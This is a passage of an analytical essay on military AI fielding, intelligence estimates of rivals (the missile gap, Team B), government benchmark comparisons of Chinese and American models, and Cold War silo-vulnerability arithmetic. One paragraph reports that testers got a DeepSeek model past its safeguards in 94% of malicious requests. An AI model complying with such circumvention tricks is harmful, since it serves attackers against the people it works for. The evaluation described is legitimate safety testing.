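Soldiers find faults that engineers overlook. An early version of the NGC2 tablet required them to type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, Ellis told Axios, and the vendors redesigned the login. Israeli data from wartime use also revealed the Patriot's clock error two weeks before the Scud strike on Dhahran, according to the auditors' 1992 report on the system's failure there.

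However, the soldiers at Fort Irwin found the heat and connection problems in a realistic exercise with blank ammunition, so their findings support better testing at least as much as earlier fielding. Using a system is also a poor way to find some faults. Troops notice when a radio overheats, but they would not notice an intruder copying their plans, especially on a system that keeps no log. A wrong target recommendation can also go unnoticed if nobody investigates the strike. Someone has to look for these faults deliberately, and it is better to do so before the system is used in combat.

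#### Whether repairs come in time

Software is easier to repair than a ship's hull, and GAO itself recommends testing and improving products in repeated cycles. But developers still have to make the repairs, and they have less incentive to do so once the customer depends on the product. The Army's earlier battlefield network, WIN-T, is a discouraging precedent. By 2016 the Army had deployed the $12 billion system to 11 combat brigades, according to International Business Times' *US Army's $12bn mobile internet network contains cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. DOT&E had repeatedly warned about its weaknesses, and in 2015 found it improved but still vulnerable, as Fortune (2016) reported. An Army spokesman called cyber protection "an ongoing effort". In 2017 the Army stopped buying the network, partly because it was vulnerable to jamming and cyberattack.

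A patch also cannot undo some harms, such as the theft of plans or deaths in a mistaken strike. Kane and Chaudhry add that soldiers stop using systems they have learned to distrust. A model that fails badly in its first month may therefore sit unused even after its developers have fixed it, in which case rushing it into service would have gained nothing.

The premises support early fielding in fewer cases than its advocates claim. It makes sense when the likely faults are ones that users will notice, that do limited damage and that developers can quickly correct, such as a bad login screen or an overheating antenna. It makes much less sense when the risk is hidden access by an enemy or errors in choosing targets. A 30-day deadline and a general power to waive tests apply equally to both kinds of problem.

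## Estimates of a rival's capability

People who want to field military AI quickly often argue that a rival will otherwise field it first. Analysts estimating a rival's strength face three separate questions: what the rival has now, what it could build by a given date, and what it intends to build. A photograph of a missile on its launcher is evidence of what the rival has. The size of its factories is evidence of what it could build, and its plans, budgets and past choices are evidence of what it intends.

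A worst-case estimate describes what the rival could build if it spared no expense and nothing went wrong. Planners need such estimates to decide how large a safety margin to keep, but people easily mistake them for forecasts. Suppose a rival has tested one missile and no one has seen any others. An analyst calculates that its factories could make 200 a year, assumes that a hostile government would want all of them, and reports that the rival will have 400 in two years.

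### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had flown an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, recounts how American agencies then tried to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that mass production was under way, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

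By February 1960 most agencies had stopped believing in a Soviet crash programme. An expert panel had expected 30 to 40 test flights by the previous summer, and there had been only 25. But the agencies still based their forecasts on what Soviet industry could produce, using the output of one factory for the low figures and two factories for the high ones.

The table shows how many launchers each party expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1961 and mid-1963. The later figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and three declassified estimates: the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

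| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200; 350–450 | 185; 640 | Low end of the majority's range |
| August 1960 | 150; 400 | 200; 700 | 50; 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100; 150–300 | At least 120; 550 | "A few"; 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (that month); 75–125 | About 50; 250 | No separate figure |
| Actual number | 4; 91 | | |

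The majority's February 1960 forecast for the following year was therefore at least 35 times too high. The analysts correctly judged what the Soviet Union could build, but after watching it keep testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, they assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. The SS-6 flew well, but it was huge and ran on fuel that crews could not store in it for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better missile.

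#### Why the agencies disagreed

By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and could not understand why they saw no trace of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

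The significance of finding no Soviet missile complexes depended on how much of the country had been searched. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten complexes scattered at random over the suitable areas. If American cameras had covered a tenth of those areas, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so finding none would prove little. If they had covered half, the chance would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

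In August 1960 the agencies admitted that they had too little direct evidence to establish the scale of the programme. They relied on Soviet strategic ideas, production habits and "our sense of the tempo" of the work. The Air Force, which inferred from Soviet doctrine and history that Moscow wanted clear superiority, gave the highest forecast.

Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes in that estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, which ran America's own bombers and ICBMs, stood to gain from a large Soviet force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, stood to gain from a small one, and their figures were the closest to the truth. Since all three services had a stake, a reader could not have picked out the most accurate figures by checking who stood to gain.

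#### The gap in politics

In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, and that the intelligence agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. The change was sensible but sounded like a trick. A year earlier, his predecessor had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson called in the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, to explain why the basis for the estimates had changed. Dulles answered that his agency also had more evidence, but would not describe some of the sources.

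Air Force generals said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy America's retaliatory forces, and influential senators, including John F. Kennedy, often supported them. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), an intelligence official's recollection, describes how Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in his 1960 presidential campaign and blamed it on the Eisenhower administration.

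#### Satellite photographs

The first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union arrived in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax that Khrushchev encouraged. Even so, the June 1961 estimate remained high. Analysts had reasonably good evidence of two to four missile complexes but assumed that 10 to 15 existed, to allow for those they had missed.

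By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas, and they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, leaked the main finding in The Washington Post. The agencies now forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, while the Air Force still dissented and predicted 250. The actual number was 91. The American build-up continued despite the correction, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

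American analysts sometimes underestimated Soviet forces too. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former analyst and diplomat Raymond Garthoff, points out that in 1960 the same agencies expected about 250 launchers for shorter-range Soviet missiles, and the number eventually reached 709. Garthoff argues that the estimators cared most about attacks on America and assumed that Soviet planners had the same priorities, while those planners also worried about the American and allied forces near their borders.

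### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics complained that official estimates were too low. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed that a separate group analyse the same secret evidence. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the experiment in 1976. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes three outside panels. Two dealt with technical questions such as the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives and became famous as Team B.

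#### Method and claims

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the panel's members were "deliberately selected" from analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the official one. They had twelve weeks at most. They reread the official estimates back to 1962. They argued that the CIA relied too heavily on photographs and intercepted signals, and filled the gaps by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, which they called "mirror-imaging". Team B gave more weight to Soviet military writings, history and political doctrine.

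They concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war and ultimately sought global dominance, and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. They thought the civilian economy placed no real limit on Soviet strategic forces. They also expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 and warned that these could reach the United States if refuelled in the air.

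Team B's treatment of submarines shows a weakness in its method. Team B knew that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways of finding American submarines without listening for them, such as detecting the wakes they leave on the surface. It had no evidence of a working system, found this absence "difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some such systems. An analyst who reasons this way treats even a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment, so no result can count against the claim.

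#### What people later learned

According to the political scientist Anne Hessing Cahn, the Soviet Union had 235 Backfire bombers in 1984, less than half the number Team B had forecast. Garthoff notes that the Soviet Union used them mainly against targets near its borders, as the CIA had expected. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since about 1976, the year Team B described an intense build-up.

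Team B had also misread a correction to the CIA's figures. The agency had just doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, and Team B treated this as proof that the Soviets gave priority to their military. But the CIA estimated spending by counting weapons and then working out what they cost. Its count was much the same, so the new figure mostly meant that Soviet factories were less efficient than analysts had thought.

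Intentions are harder to check. Soviet generals did plan to fight a nuclear war, as Team B had read in their books. But former Soviet officials quoted by History News Network later told interviewers that they had felt insecure even with more ICBMs than the United States, because they thought American intentions were aggressive. A country may prepare to win a war it fears and does not want. Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, concluded that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" proved wrong. He had helped write some of the earlier estimates, so he was not a neutral judge, but the bomber and spending figures support his conclusion.

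#### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders could point to a real failure in official estimates. In his separate remarks in the Senate report, Senator Malcolm Wallop recounts that official analysts first predicted the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that they would not greatly exceed it, and were wrong both times. The committee agreed that outside review was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical matters.

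The committee nevertheless found that the choice of members had made the outcome "predetermined". Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that people who disagree are the right ones to choose to look for a mistake, and that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the missile gap. That is a fair defence of appointing critics, but nobody appointed a second panel to argue that the Soviet threat was smaller than the official estimate. Moynihan also proposed judging an argument by how well it predicts and explains recent events. Team B's forecasts do badly by that standard, although it was right that the estimates of the 1960s had been too low.

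Some of the report's admirers think its criticisms still apply. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report, says that some of the same analytical pitfalls still distort American assessments of adversaries.

### Measuring Chinese models

A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but it cannot show how well software works. American analysts of Chinese AI have an advantage over their predecessors because they can download and test many of the models made by China's leading developers, which are open to anyone. They cannot do this with China's unreleased models or its military software.

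The US government assesses rivals' AI capabilities through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which also administers controls on chip exports. In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The gaps were largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

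BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used tricks meant to get round the safeguards, against 8% for the American models. This is a good reason for a company not to put the model in charge of its customer accounts, but it is not evidence that the Chinese military is behind, because an officer planning a cyberattack would prefer a model that complies.

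#### The eight-month lag

CAISI tested DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97% | 96–100% |
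| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 71% |

To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best match the results and converts them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

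The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On DeepSeek's selection, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. Tests on which every model scores near the maximum cannot reveal a gap, so a selection full of them favors whoever is behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some private ones, whose answers developers could not easily have used to train their models. Both choices strengthen its assessment, but outsiders cannot check the private tests.

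CAISI's weighting is also open to objection. It gives cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning equal weight, so one set of puzzles can count for as much as three mathematics contests. Someone who cares about satellite imagery would choose quite different tests. In CAISI's favour, it reported that V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that was awkward for American companies.

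A lag measured in months can shrink even when the difference in ability stays the same. If both countries' models start improving twice as fast, China will need half as many months to close the same difference, and it will seem to be catching up.

Assessments of the gap between American and Chinese models differ. Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that it had effectively closed, according to the State of AI Report. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and DW described China as only a few months behind. The apparent gap depends on which American model is used for comparison. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

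### Chinese assessments

Chinese developers often assess their own progress more modestly than their benchmark charts suggest. DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, a founder of the AI company Zhipu, said that the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

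Chinese official statements combine ambition with admissions of weakness. In its 2017 plan for AI, the government set the goal of leading the world by 2030 but acknowledged that China lacked major original results. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country had to face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of journal articles by Chinese defence experts. Many of the experts doubted that China's armed forces had the data, sensors and networks to use AI well, and some worried that the systems would be unreliable or vulnerable to attack. Americans who know only the AI test scores may miss these problems.

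Khrushchev exaggerated to frighten an enemy, and a Chinese researcher who stresses a lag may also have a motive, perhaps to get more chips or a larger budget. These admissions are still useful evidence when they name a particular obstacle that others can check, such as a shortage of labelled battlefield data.

### How people use a lead or a lag

Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that, after the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". In this case, officials used China's lag to steer buyers towards American products.

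China's progress in AI can be used to argue for or against export controls. In January 2025, when an earlier DeepSeek model alarmed investors, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that its success made controls on chip exports more important. That May, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies on. Each man's conclusion suited his company, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Nvidia wants to sell to China. Test scores could not settle the disagreement, which depends on how good Chinese models would have been with more American chips.

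The usual claim about fielding military AI is that China may overtake the United States. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world leader in AI within a decade. Those words describe China's potential and intentions, but not what its armed forces have. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy similarly treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned systems.

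### The argument from a rival's progress

Stated in full, the argument for speed goes like this:

1. The rival is close to fielding a decisive system.
2. Caution at home slows us down.
3. So we should cut caution.

#### Evidence of a decisive system

A system is decisive if it would change who wins a war or who is willing to start one. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives one of the more detailed accounts of what such a system might be. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware to about a tenth. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage reverses. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors to destroy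 a rival's nuclear forces and stop any missiles that survived.

Pimpale's claim is about what a country could build. He lists six requirements that an attacker must meet at once, including finding every submarine. If each had an independent 70% chance of success, the chance of meeting all six would be about 12%. He would reply that they are not independent, because cheap engineering would help with several of them, and this does raise the figure. But one of his methods, detecting submarine wakes by radar, resembles the research that made Team B suspicious in 1976, and fifty years later he still presents it as working in certain conditions.

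Evidence that a rival was close to fielding a capability would include large orders, working factories, units training with the equipment, and exercises in which the equipment succeeded against an opponent. Outsiders can count radar satellites and interceptors in orbit. Software is harder to observe, but armies that use it still have to buy computers, train operators and send data to the front.

Model scores are weak evidence by comparison, because a country's best model may not be the one its armed forces use. CAISI's comparison included a Claude model from Anthropic, but the Pentagon has excluded that company's products from its systems. Armed forces may also use a model from another country. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. The benchmarks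 also use problems that have known answers and involve no enemy.

Cyber operations are a partial exception because the model can do much of the work itself. The gap between 32% and 71% on CAISI's cybersecurity challenges is therefore more relevant than any mathematics score. But the challenges did not include defenders who notice an intruder and respond.

#### Evidence that caution causes delay

Programme records could show how many days each project lost to testing, contracts, missing parts and the faults that Michael Gilmore mostly blamed for delays. The effect of a delay also depends on the rival's position. If the United States leads by eight months, a four-week security check uses up about an eighth of the lead. If China is level, the same check could put the United States a month behind, but only if Chinese forces skip theirs.

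#### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if a rival is close and caution causes delay, being less cautious helps only if the hurried system works and the rival does not respond by cutting its own tests. Pimpale himself warns that governments may enlarge their arsenals and shorten the time they allow for decisions if they merely believe their deterrent is at risk. That would raise the risk of war before anyone had built the decisive system.

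The argument for shortening tests to keep up with a rival is strongest when analysts have seen the rival's system in the field and a particular test is delaying the system meant to counter it. If the likely faults are minor, officials could shorten that test and keep the others. A lag of a few months on public benchmarks doesn't show that the rival has fielded a system or that a test is delaying the response.

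## Nuclear force planning and the vulnerability calculation

Estimates of a rival's weapons affect decisions most directly when planners put them into a formula. During the Cold War, American officials decided how many nuclear missiles to build, and where to put them, partly by calculating how many would survive a Soviet attack. The result depended heavily on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which American analysts could only estimate from a distance.

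### From accuracy to numbers of missiles

Both countries kept most of their land-based missiles in silos, underground concrete launchers built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within a certain distance, which engineers call the lethal radius (LR). This radius grows with the warhead's explosive power and shrinks as builders make the silo stronger. If warheads scatter around the aim point in a normal distribution that is equal in all directions, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

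P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

*Notes on Firing Theory* also gives this standard result. By definition, half the warheads land more than one CEP from the aim point. About 6% (0.5⁴) land more than two CEPs away.

If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, one warhead has about a 94% chance of destroying its target silo, and an attacker that aims one warhead at each of 1,000 silos would leave about 63 intact. If the true CEP is 25% larger than the estimate, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP falls from 2 to 1.6, the chance of destroying each silo falls to about 83%, and about 170 silos survive.

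The effect on the size of a missile force is just as large. A planner who wants 100 missiles to survive such an attack needs 1,600 silos on the first estimate and about 590 on the second, if the attacker has a warhead for each silo. A 25% error in a figure that only the other side can measure directly would nearly triple the number of silos the planner orders.

Accuracy mattered much more than explosive power in these calculations. A warhead's lethal radius grows only with the cube root of its power, so halving the CEP has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

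To estimate the cost of protecting a new American missile, the Congressional Budget Office (1979) needed estimates of the number and characteristics of Soviet missiles. It also needed a figure for how many American warheads ought to survive, which was a policy choice. The cost model could be no more reliable than these inputs.

### What the formula leaves out

The basic formula assumes that every missile works and that no warhead interferes with another. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) calculated how much these assumptions matter. Its example was the Soviet SS-19, which carried six warheads of about half a megaton each and had an estimated CEP of 250 metres. To destroy an American Minuteman silo, a warhead had to explode within roughly 300 metres of it. One warhead would succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of two would succeed 86% of the time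 (1 − 0.37²).

They then made the attack more realistic:

| Assumption | Silos destroyed by two warheads each |
|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% |
| Three missiles in four work | 72% |
| As above, and the CEP is 10% larger | 66% |
| As above, but with the original CEP and silos 20% stronger | 68% |
| Three in four work, and the first explosions disturb the second wave | 65% |
| As above, and missiles spared by failed warheads take off between the waves | 56% |
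| Every uncertain quantity turns out badly for the attacker | 45% |

Engineers call the interference between warheads fratricide. If two warheads arrive together, the radiation from the first explosion destroys the second. If the second arrives minutes later, it flies at about six kilometres a second into a cloud of dust and debris, which can wear away its nose or destroy it. Waiting longer lets more debris settle but also gives the defender time to launch, and a missile rising from its silo moves slowly enough to get through the dust. The attacker could try to stop it by exploding additional warheads above the silos.

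Sending a third warhead to each silo would help the attacker little. In the attacker's worst case, it would raise the share of silos destroyed from 45% to 57%. The Soviet Union would use 1,000 more warheads to destroy about 250 American warheads.

Nobody could fully check the vulnerability calculation, because no silo had ever been exposed to a nuclear explosion. Even American engineers estimated the strength of their own silos from theory and scale models.

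Bunn and Tsipis argued that American officials had presented only one side of the uncertainty. A cautious defender assumes that the enemy's missiles work well, and so arrives at an alarming figure for its own vulnerability. A cautious attacker has to assume that its own missiles may not work well, which gives it a reason not to attack.

Their argument assumes a cautious attacker. Leaders who thought war was unavoidable might accept poor odds. American agencies judged in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) that Soviet leaders would probably lack high confidence in their forces, but would try to strike first if they had convincing evidence of a coming American attack. Uncertainty about the result is therefore a strong deterrent in peacetime but a weaker one in a severe crisis.

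### The window of vulnerability

In October 1977 Soviet engineers began testing improved versions of three missiles, including the SS-19 and the larger SS-18. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) recounts that American analysts apparently took them for missiles they had not expected until the early or mid-1980s, and estimated their circular error probable at 220 to 280 metres. In 1978 the agencies projected that within ten years, no more than about 17 of 1,000 American silo-based missiles would survive an attack with two warheads per silo.

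Advocates of a new American missile, the MX, argued that silo-based missiles were the only American weapons able to destroy Soviet silos. If the Soviet Union destroyed those missiles, they said, a president could retaliate only against Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union would then destroy American cities in return. A president who foresaw this might give way in a crisis. They called the years before the new missiles arrived the "window of vulnerability".

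This argument required Soviet missiles to be accurate, and it also required Soviet leaders to believe that an American president would hold back the submarines and bombers after such an attack. The second premise was weak even if the accuracy estimates were right, because American intelligence thought those forces could destroy more than 70% of the Soviet Union's economic value.

The estimates nevertheless went largely unchallenged in public debate. The New York Review of Books noted that neither main candidate in the 1980 presidential campaign questioned missile accuracy, and the test results behind the figures were among the government's most closely guarded secrets.

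#### Putting the MX in the old silos

Congress and the Reagan administration could not agree on a way to hide or protect the MX missile. The original plan was for 200 missiles in a survivable arrangement (Zwart, 2012). In April 1983, President Reagan endorsed a commission's proposal to put 100 in Minuteman silos (Reagan Library, 1983). The plan eventually shrank to 50 missiles in existing, vulnerable silos (Zwart, 2012).

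This was hard to reconcile with the original argument, because each MX carried ten warheads and was a more attractive target than the missile it replaced. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 770 MX warheads, even in conditions unfavourable to the attacker.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs*, the commission, led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, answered that a missile could help deter an attack even if its survival depended on other forces. An enemy that could not hit silos and bomber bases at the same moment would give one of them warning by attacking the other. This argument was sensible, but it applied equally to the Minuteman missiles, so it also answered most of the concern about a "window of vulnerability". Miller, in *Leaning on Scowcroft*, called the report a "shrewdly crafted political package" meant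 to win over several groups.

#### The SS-19 revision

In 1985 the CIA concluded that the SS-19 was much less accurate than it had thought. Gordon's *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the agency had raised its estimate of the missile's CEP by "better than a third", to around 400 metres. Podvig cites a larger change, from about 220 to 390 metres. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) kept the old estimate and dissented in a footnote.

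This mattered because, under the formula, two warheads with a lethal radius of 300 metres and 75% missile reliability destroy a silo 72% of the time if the CEP is 250 metres, but only about 43% of the time if it is 400 metres. A State Department official told Gordon that the SS-19 was "no longer a silo killer".

By then the earlier estimate had influenced both arms control and weapons purchases. After 1977 the Carter administration, which had previously concentrated on the SS-18, accepted a limit on all Soviet land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger often cited the accuracy of both missiles when he argued for the MX. One official told the newspaper that the lower estimate might now help the administration defend its plan to put the MX in fixed silos.

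The CIA and the DIA relied on the same observations of Soviet tests. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon*, reported that one explanation for their disagreement was that the CIA served many parts of the government, while the DIA served only the Pentagon. Pentagon officials said they preferred to err on the side of caution. The CIA's estimates were sometimes the more alarming ones. It thought an SS-18 might carry up to 14 warheads, while the DIA thought it probably carried 10.

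#### What the Soviet records show

Podvig later compared the American estimates with Soviet documents kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The documents give the improved SS-19 a CEP of 350 to 430 metres, which supports the CIA's revision. But they also give the improved SS-18 a CEP of about 370 metres, and American agencies had not made a similar correction for that missile, which carried more warheads in total. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985), the agencies disagreed only over whether two SS-18 warheads had about a 70% or an 80 to 85% chance of destroying a silo. With the Soviet accuracy figure, the same calculation as before gives a chance of less than 50%.

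American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. They thought the silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, and some estimates were 15,000 or more. According to the documents, the strongest could withstand 1,500, and about 40% could withstand 150 or less. Both errors exaggerated the Soviet advantage by making American missiles seem easier to destroy, and Soviet missiles harder to destroy, than they were.

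The records come mainly from one official's papers. The Soviet test flights were also shorter than the wartime routes, so the missiles might have been even less accurate in a war.

People who worried that American missile silos were vulnerable were wrong mostly about when they would become so. In 1988 the Soviet Union began deploying a missile with a CEP of about 220 metres. *ICBM vulnerability*, a review in the *American Journal of Physics*, concluded that the silos might still be safe at the time of its publication but would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. Podvig calculates that in 1991 Soviet forces had barely reached the capability that American agencies had credited them with a decade earlier. A ten-year error is serious in force planning because a country needs about that long to develop a new missile.

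### The damage from fire

Planners also need to know how much damage their own weapons would do. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden of Stanford University found that for half a century American planners calculated the damage from nuclear blast but not from fire. A nuclear explosion can start fires over a wide area that may merge into a single mass fire. Eden reports that fire from modern warheads would often destroy two to five times as much area as blast.

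Leaving out fire damage could inflate the number of weapons planners thought they needed. Suppose an industrial region covers 300 square kilometres and the blast from one warhead destroys 50 of them. A planner who counts only blast assigns six warheads to the region, but if each warhead's fire destroys 150, two would be enough.

Eden's explanation is organisational. Before and during the Second World War, American air officers developed a doctrine of precision bombing with high explosives and hired structural engineers to predict how buildings would collapse. After the war, similar experts studied nuclear weapons and focused their questions, test instruments and money on blast. By the 1950s they had a detailed system for predicting blast damage and nothing comparable for fire. Planners left fire out of their calculations because they could not predict it, and so had little reason to fund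 research that might have made it predictable.

One objection is that the same air force burned down much of Tokyo in March 1945, so it knew what fire could do. Eden answers that different specialists, many of them fire-protection engineers, had worked on the incendiary raids, and that their knowledge never became part of the post-war system. This is plausible and consistent with the missile defence case, where experts' disciplines influenced which parts of the subject officials heard about.

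Defenders of the planners say fire damage is harder to predict than blast damage because it depends on weather, terrain and what buildings contain. The fires at Nagasaki, a hilly city, covered less ground than those at Hiroshima. A planner who must guarantee a given level of damage may reasonably count only the effects that are sure to occur. Eden replies that blast also looked unpredictable until the government had spent years studying it. In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and others developed ways to predict fire damage, but the Pentagon stopped funding the work in the early 1990s before planners had adopted it. The uncertainty is a good reason to use a low estimate for fire damage, but not to set it at zero.

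Leaving out fire helped the services ask for more weapons, but that is weak evidence that they left it out for that reason. Eden's account explains the omission without assuming that anyone acted in bad faith. Her finding also matters much less for the silo calculation than for plans against cities, factories and bases, because fire does little to a missile in a concrete silo.

### How much destruction was enough

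Planners need more than damage estimates, even perfect ones, to decide when to stop buying weapons. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, set a stopping point that he called assured destruction. In 1965 he told Congress that the United States should be able to absorb a surprise attack and then destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered this to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

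Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for McNamara, published figures in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that show where the thresholds came from:

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Going from 400 warheads to 800 destroys only one more percentage point of industry. McNamara's analysts set the thresholds roughly where further weapons achieved little more. This is a sound way to decide when another missile is poor value, but it does not show how much destruction would deter a Soviet leader, which nobody could measure. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that real political leaders would regard the loss of even one city as a catastrophic mistake. If he was right, a far smaller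 force would have been enough. If the table leaves out fire, as Eden's history suggests, fewer warheads would also have met McNamara's own thresholds.

The thresholds helped McNamara argue against the Air Force, some of whose generals wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles. The government stopped at 1,000, a number it had largely settled on before he announced the thresholds. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), David Halberstam recounts that when Kennedy asked McNamara why he needed 950 missiles if fewer would do, McNamara answered that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered". The thresholds therefore look more like a justification for a political compromise than the reason for it, though they helped keep the number from rising.

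### Whether AI could find hidden nuclear forces

The Soviet Union responded to the growing danger to its silos by moving missiles out of them. In 1988 the CIA projected that missiles on trucks, trains and submarines would come to make up well over half of the deployed Soviet force. The silo formula is of little use for such weapons because the attacker does not know where to aim. These weapons give a country a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

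Some analysts now think that AI could make hidden weapons findable. The argument runs as follows:

1. Sensors can detect submarines and mobile launchers.
2. Software can combine the data well enough to tell real targets from false ones.
3. The attacker can follow each target until a weapon arrives.
4. The attacker can strike all of them at almost the same time.
5. The defender's countermeasures fail.
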